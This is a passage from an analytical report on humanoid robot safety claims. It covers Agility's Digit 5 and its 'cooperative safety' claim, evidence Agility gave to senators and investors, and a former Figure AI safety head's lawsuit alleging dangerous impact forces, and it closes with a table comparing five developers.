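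### What Agility means by "cooperatively safe"

When Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, it claimed that the robot could work near people without barriers, which it calls cooperative safety. The company defines this as sharing a space with people "at a safe distance". Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, described it in a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal as working "in close proximity with people". These definitions differ, since a robot that sits down whenever someone comes within 6 metres would meet the first but not the second. Neither specifies a distance. Agility also calls cooperative safety a designation, but doesn't say who awards it or what test a robot has to pass.

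Agility claims that bystanders should be safe without having to do anything. Digit 5 looks for people nearby, stops or sits down if it has to, and warns them with lights and sounds before it moves. A separate safety controller and a stop pendant serve as backups. This is the right kind of mechanism for a 129-kilogram robot because no one has to push it away.

Agility is also clearer than Tesla or 1X about its robot's operating conditions. Its engineers began by asking which tasks the robot should be safe for, where, and around whom. Their answer so far is industrial work in factories and warehouses. The company accepts that working in shops and homes will require better technology and more evidence.

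The earlier calculation gave a safe distance of about 5 metres for a humanoid 1.7 metres tall. Demaitre reports that Digit 5 can reach up to 7.2 feet (2.2 metres), so if it fell with its arms raised, its hands could land about that far away. If it walks and stops as quickly as the robot in that calculation, the safe distance is about 5.6 metres, or more if it has to finish sitting down before the person arrives.

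Diez told Bloomberg that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with a 10-by-20-foot plexiglass enclosure. That enclosure takes up about 19 square metres. Without walls, a Digit would have to stop for anyone within 5.6 metres, which covers about 99 square metres, about five times as much space. People could still walk through that area, and shelves would often block part of it. But in a busy aisle the robot would spend much of its shift sitting down. Its owner would then have a reason to shorten the distance, so it matters who can change that setting.

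The distance also doesn't protect a person the robot fails to detect. Agility proposes two sensible principles for AI that performs safety functions. Developers should measure how well the AI performs, including whether the system detects the AI's failures, and they should keep monitoring it in use for conditions that nobody anticipated. By these principles, Agility should be able to state what share of people Digit 5 fails to detect at 6 metres, and how that share changes when the person is crouching or the lights are dim. Neither its account of cooperative safety nor Bloomberg's launch report gives such a figure.

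Digit 5 can also swap its gripper for a paddle, pincher, claw or five-fingered hand, and evidence gathered with one attachment would not fully cover the others.

### What the field inspection covered

In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had passed a field inspection by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory at a customer's e-commerce warehouse. OSHA recognises these laboratories, which are usually private, as competent to test and certify certain products. According to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*, such inspections cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers to people who interact with the machine. The company says that passing let it give Digit a new job, handling totes for recycling.

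This outside check is more than Tesla, 1X or Satyress appears to have made public, but it covers only one installation. Agility acknowledges that these inspections are specific to a site, yet wrongly calls Digit "regulatory-approved" in the same announcement. OSHA recognised the laboratory, and no American regulator approves humanoids for warehouse work.

The announcement doesn't name the laboratory, the customer or the version of Digit. The version is very unlikely to have been Digit 5, because Agility unveiled that model ten months later, with new legs and a new safety system. At the time of the announcement, every Digit in the field worked behind barriers, so the inspectors presumably judged a robot that people could not reach. Their approval may have been justified, but it is hardly evidence that the redesigned robot is safe without barriers.

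Agility Robotics also says that it built Digit to comply with six standards, including ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. The reference to ISO 13849 means little without a performance level, so a buyer needs to know which level Digit 5's protective stop reaches and whether the calculation of that level includes the balancing software.

The international standard for industrial robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft, so no laboratory can yet certify Digit 5 against it. Agility is helping to write the standard. Outsiders could already examine the robot's safety controller, stopping times and person detector. The detector runs on NVIDIA's Halos platform, but a certificate for the platform would not show how often the detector on a walking robot misses a warehouse worker. Agility does not appear to have announced an outside certificate for Digit 5 as a whole.

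There is still time to get one. In March 2026 Agility said it was on track to deliver the first cooperatively safe humanoid that year, but Koetsier reports that Digit 5 will ship in 2027. The delay is a good sign if Agility is using it for testing.

Agility may face closer scrutiny in Europe, where it plans to expand from early 2027, just as the Machinery Regulation takes effect. A notified body may have to assess Digit 5's person detector, depending on whether the detector counts as self-evolving.

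### What Agility told senators and investors

Companies tend to choose their words more carefully when a false statement has legal consequences. Agility has recently made claims in two such settings, a Senate hearing and a securities filing.

Shelton (2026), Agility's co-founder and chairman, said in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March that safety often lags behind technical ability, and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". That is very close to the definition of a safety case. Agility probably already has much of the data, including how often Digit falls, how long it takes to stop and how often staff have to intervene. By Shelton's own standard, Agility should publish the argument before Digit 5 starts work among people.

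Shelton also described Digit as doing repetitive work "alongside human coworkers", which a senator could easily have taken to mean in a shared workspace. At that time every deployed Digit was behind barriers, so the description was true only in the sense that people worked in the same building.

Shelton also raised security in the testimony, but only about a competitor, warning that researchers had found a way to take over a Chinese humanoid remotely. Digit connects to Agility Arc, a cloud platform that coordinates fleets of robots, but Shelton did not tell the senators what an intruder with access to Arc could make a Digit do. The answer may be reassuring if the safety controller accepts changes to its settings only from someone standing beside the robot.

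Agility is going public by merging with a company set up for that purpose, so it had to file a registration document, an S-4, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue over material misstatements in it. According to Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, the filing shows sales of $1.8 million in 2025 against an operating loss of $140 million. Agility cautions that its projections depend on many assumptions, and that contracts, timing, prices and use could differ from what it expects.

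Bloomberg reported about $300 million in multiyear orders for Digit, and Crowe adds that they come from one customer. In June Agility said the orders depended on contractual milestones. If these include Digit 5 passing the customer's own safety review, a large and knowledgeable buyer will be checking the robot. Agility will be under pressure to ship if they concern only delivery dates and output.

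Jonathan Hurst, another Agility co-founder, told investors in June that safety was the biggest obstacle to adoption and that the business could grow with Digit 5. Agility therefore has a strong reason both to make the robot safe and to conclude that it already is.

Better evidence could arrive quickly if Agility meets its projections. The company expects to deploy about 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Each runs for 90 minutes on a battery that charges in nine minutes, so it could work nearly 22 hours a day. At that pace, 800 robots would match Digit's entire record of 65,000 hours in less than four days. A full year without a serious injury would put the rate of serious injuries below about one per 2 million hours, almost a hundred times lower than the limit the existing record supports.

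But the workers around those 800 robots would bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. Agility could reduce that risk by starting with ten robots in aisles that people seldom enter, then adding more only if falls, missed detections and staff interventions stayed below limits set in advance. It would also have to record how many hours the robots operated with people nearby.

Liability to investors doesn't guarantee this kind of disclosure. A filing can give investors enough information to decide whether to buy shares and still leave out how many times the robots fell, which someone working near them would want to know.

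### Figure's former head of safety

Figure AI is a Californian company that plans to sell humanoids for factories and homes. Investors valued it at $39 billion in September 2025. One of its public safety claims concerns battery fires. In June 2025, Robert Gruendel, then its head of product safety, said the company believed its lithium-ion battery was the safest in any humanoid, and credited adherence to consensus standards and "iterative testing to extremes." The claim may well be true, but a safe battery doesn't limit how hard the robot's arm can hit.

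Five months later, on 21 November 2025, Gruendel sued Figure in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed him on 2 September, days after his most direct written warnings that its robots could seriously injure people. Figure denies the allegations.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint's account of impact tests on the Figure 02 humanoid in July 2025, in which the robot allegedly moved at "super-human speed" and generated forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". Gruendel calculated that the force was more than twice that needed to fracture an adult's skull.

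Gruendel's two multiples imply that a skull breaks at about 1,300 newtons, if the pain threshold is the pain-based limit of 130 newtons for the forehead. Twenty times that limit is 2,600 newtons, which would be twice the force that breaks the skull. A force of 1,300 newtons is more than enough to break an upper jaw, but most measurements for the bones around the brain are in the thousands of newtons. Gruendel may have used a different pain threshold or a thinner bone, or may have compared pressures in one case and forces in the other.

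A rough estimate from the collision model for factory robots is that a hand with an effective mass of 4 kilograms would have to strike a forehead at about 4.6 metres a second to produce 2,600 newtons. This is more than twice the speed of most of the German crash tests. A trained boxer's fist moves faster, so either "super-human" is used loosely or the robot's hand was moving faster than this estimate.

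The object the robot hit matters even more. At 4.6 metres a second, that hand has about 42 joules of kinetic energy. In the padding experiments by Wang and colleagues, a falling weight with 49 joules produced a reading of 86,800 newtons on a bare force sensor, because almost nothing gave way. Similar blows can therefore register 2,600 newtons or about thirty times that, depending on the target. Without knowing what Figure 02 struck, nobody can convert the measured force into a chance of fracture.

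Even if the true force on a head were only a quarter of 2,600 newtons, it would be about enough to break an upper jaw. But any strong factory arm can do the same, and people control those with fences and speed limits. The more serious allegations are about whether Figure had any equivalent safeguards.

### The refrigerator, the stop button and the safety plan

Gruendel claims to have found, in the first week at Figure, no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks. *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (Kalil, 2025) summarises further allegations that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops, and that one robot came within two feet of kicking somebody in the head.

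In another alleged near miss, a robot malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator while an employee stood beside it. *Gizmodo* quotes the complaint as describing a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. A blog post, *Figure AI's Robot Cover-Up*, gives the depth as three quarters of an inch (19 millimetres), but the smaller number is more credible because it comes from the complaint itself.

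We can't infer much from either depth about what the blow would have done to a person. A refrigerator door is a thin sheet of steel over foam, and a sharp knuckle can tear it with a force that would do no damage if spread across a flat palm. If the account is right, it matters more that a fault drove the arm at a spot beside a person and nothing stopped it in time. A separate speed limit might have prevented that. An emergency stop probably would not have, because the employee would have had a fraction of a second to press it.

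Even so, an emergency stop is a basic safeguard for people who work on a robot all day. Gruendel alleges that Figure at first cooperated with efforts to add one for its employees, then largely abandoned both those efforts and the work to certify it. Figure may still have had stop buttons that worked, but certification would have shown how often they could be expected to fail and what a two-legged robot does after somebody presses one. Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, also reports the claim that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, had another safety feature removed because of how it looked. The press accounts don't identify the feature, so it could have been anything from a minor guard to an essential sensor.

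Gruendel alleges that Figure asked him to present a safety plan to two potential investors, who then put money into the company. According to Newsio (2025), which carries CNBC's report, Gruendel claims that Figure "gutted" the plan in the month the investment round closed, and he warned that this could look fraudulent. Safety plans can change for good reasons. A company that postpones sales to homes, for example, can reasonably postpone the tests for home use, but dropping those tests while keeping the sales date would be hard to defend.

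### What the lawsuit can and can't settle

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and that the allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says Figure gave a different reason at the time, a change in business direction. Five weeks before the dismissal, Gruendel had received a raise of $10,000 a year and a review praising "continued growth and impact". A jury might find this history suspicious, though employers often give vague reasons when they dismiss people. The detailed quotations in the press come from a document written by Gruendel's lawyers. Most of the coverage appeared in the weeks after the filing, before Figure had responded in court, and none of it reports a finding on the facts.

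The verdict may not resolve the safety questions either. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three grounds for the suit, all about dismissal. One requires Gruendel to have reasonably believed that the warnings revealed a breach of the law, which is possible even if the skull calculation was wrong. Under another, California law presumes retaliation when a dismissal comes within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, though the employer can rebut this. Gruendel could therefore win without proving that Figure 02 was dangerous, and Figure could win by showing that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, whether or not the robot was safe.

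Records that Figure should have, or could produce, would be much more informative:

| Allegation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| Figure 02 can fracture a skull | Force readings over time, video, the speed and mass of the moving limb, and a description of what it struck |
| A malfunctioning robot nearly hit an employee | The robot's log of commands and motor currents, the damaged door, and any investigation of the cause |
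| Figure abandoned the emergency stop work | The certification plan, the decision to end it, and results of stopping trials |
| An engineer removed a safety feature for its looks | The design-change record, including the hazard that the feature addressed and who approved its removal |
| Figure weakened its safety plan after investors had seen it | Dated copies of both versions, with the reasons for each change |
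| Near misses went unrecorded | Responses to the anonymous survey that Gruendel set up for employees, and messages from that period |

The settings used in the impact test also matter. If Gruendel's team switched off the speed limits to find the worst case, the result shows what an intruder or a serious fault could do. If the robot hit that hard during an ordinary task, the danger was much more immediate.

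Figure could also publish records that support its case. Landymore reports that Figure's robots finished an 11-month deployment at a BMW plant in the United States, where they supposedly helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Records of hours, stops and injuries from that deployment would be useful evidence, especially if workers came within the robots' reach. But they would cover only a supervised factory job, and Figure 02 is no longer the company's latest model. A new model needs its own impact tests, whether or not the allegations about the old one are true.

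Gruendel has asked for a jury trial, which could make some of these records public, though a settlement might keep them private. Without waiting for either, Figure could give an independent laboratory a current robot and publish the forces measured at the highest speed the robot's hardware allows.

### The five developers compared

Agility has the strongest outside check of the five, but it doesn't cover the robot that Agility now wants to put beside people.

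| Developer and robot | Main safety claim | Mechanism | Best public evidence | Outside check | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Optimus | People can run away from it, probably overpower it, and switch it off | Limited speed and strength; stop controls | Demonstrations and supervised factory work | None known | No published stopping tests, and reported speeds above the original limit |
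| 1X, NEO | It is light and soft enough for the home | Low weight, tendon-driven joints, padding | Published weight and design; a journalist's trial with a remote operator | None known | No published measurements of its hardest blow, its tightest squeeze or a fall onto a child-sized dummy |
| Satyress, Threehalves | People can stop it without software | Pins that lock the joints when air pressure is lost | Descriptions of the design, with component testing under way | None known | No finished robot on which to test the locks in mid-stride |
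| Agility, Digit 5 | It can work near people without barriers | Person detection, a controlled stop or sit, a separate safety controller | 65,000 hours with Digit, mostly or entirely from earlier models behind barriers | Field inspection of one site, almost certainly with an earlier model | No published rate of missed people, and no stopping tests for Digit 5 |
| Figure, Figure 02 and later models | Testing and consensus standards guide its safety work, a claim made about the battery | Battery design; no detailed public account of protection from contact | An 11-month factory deployment, without published safety data | None known for contact with people | No published impact or stopping tests to answer Gruendel's allegations |
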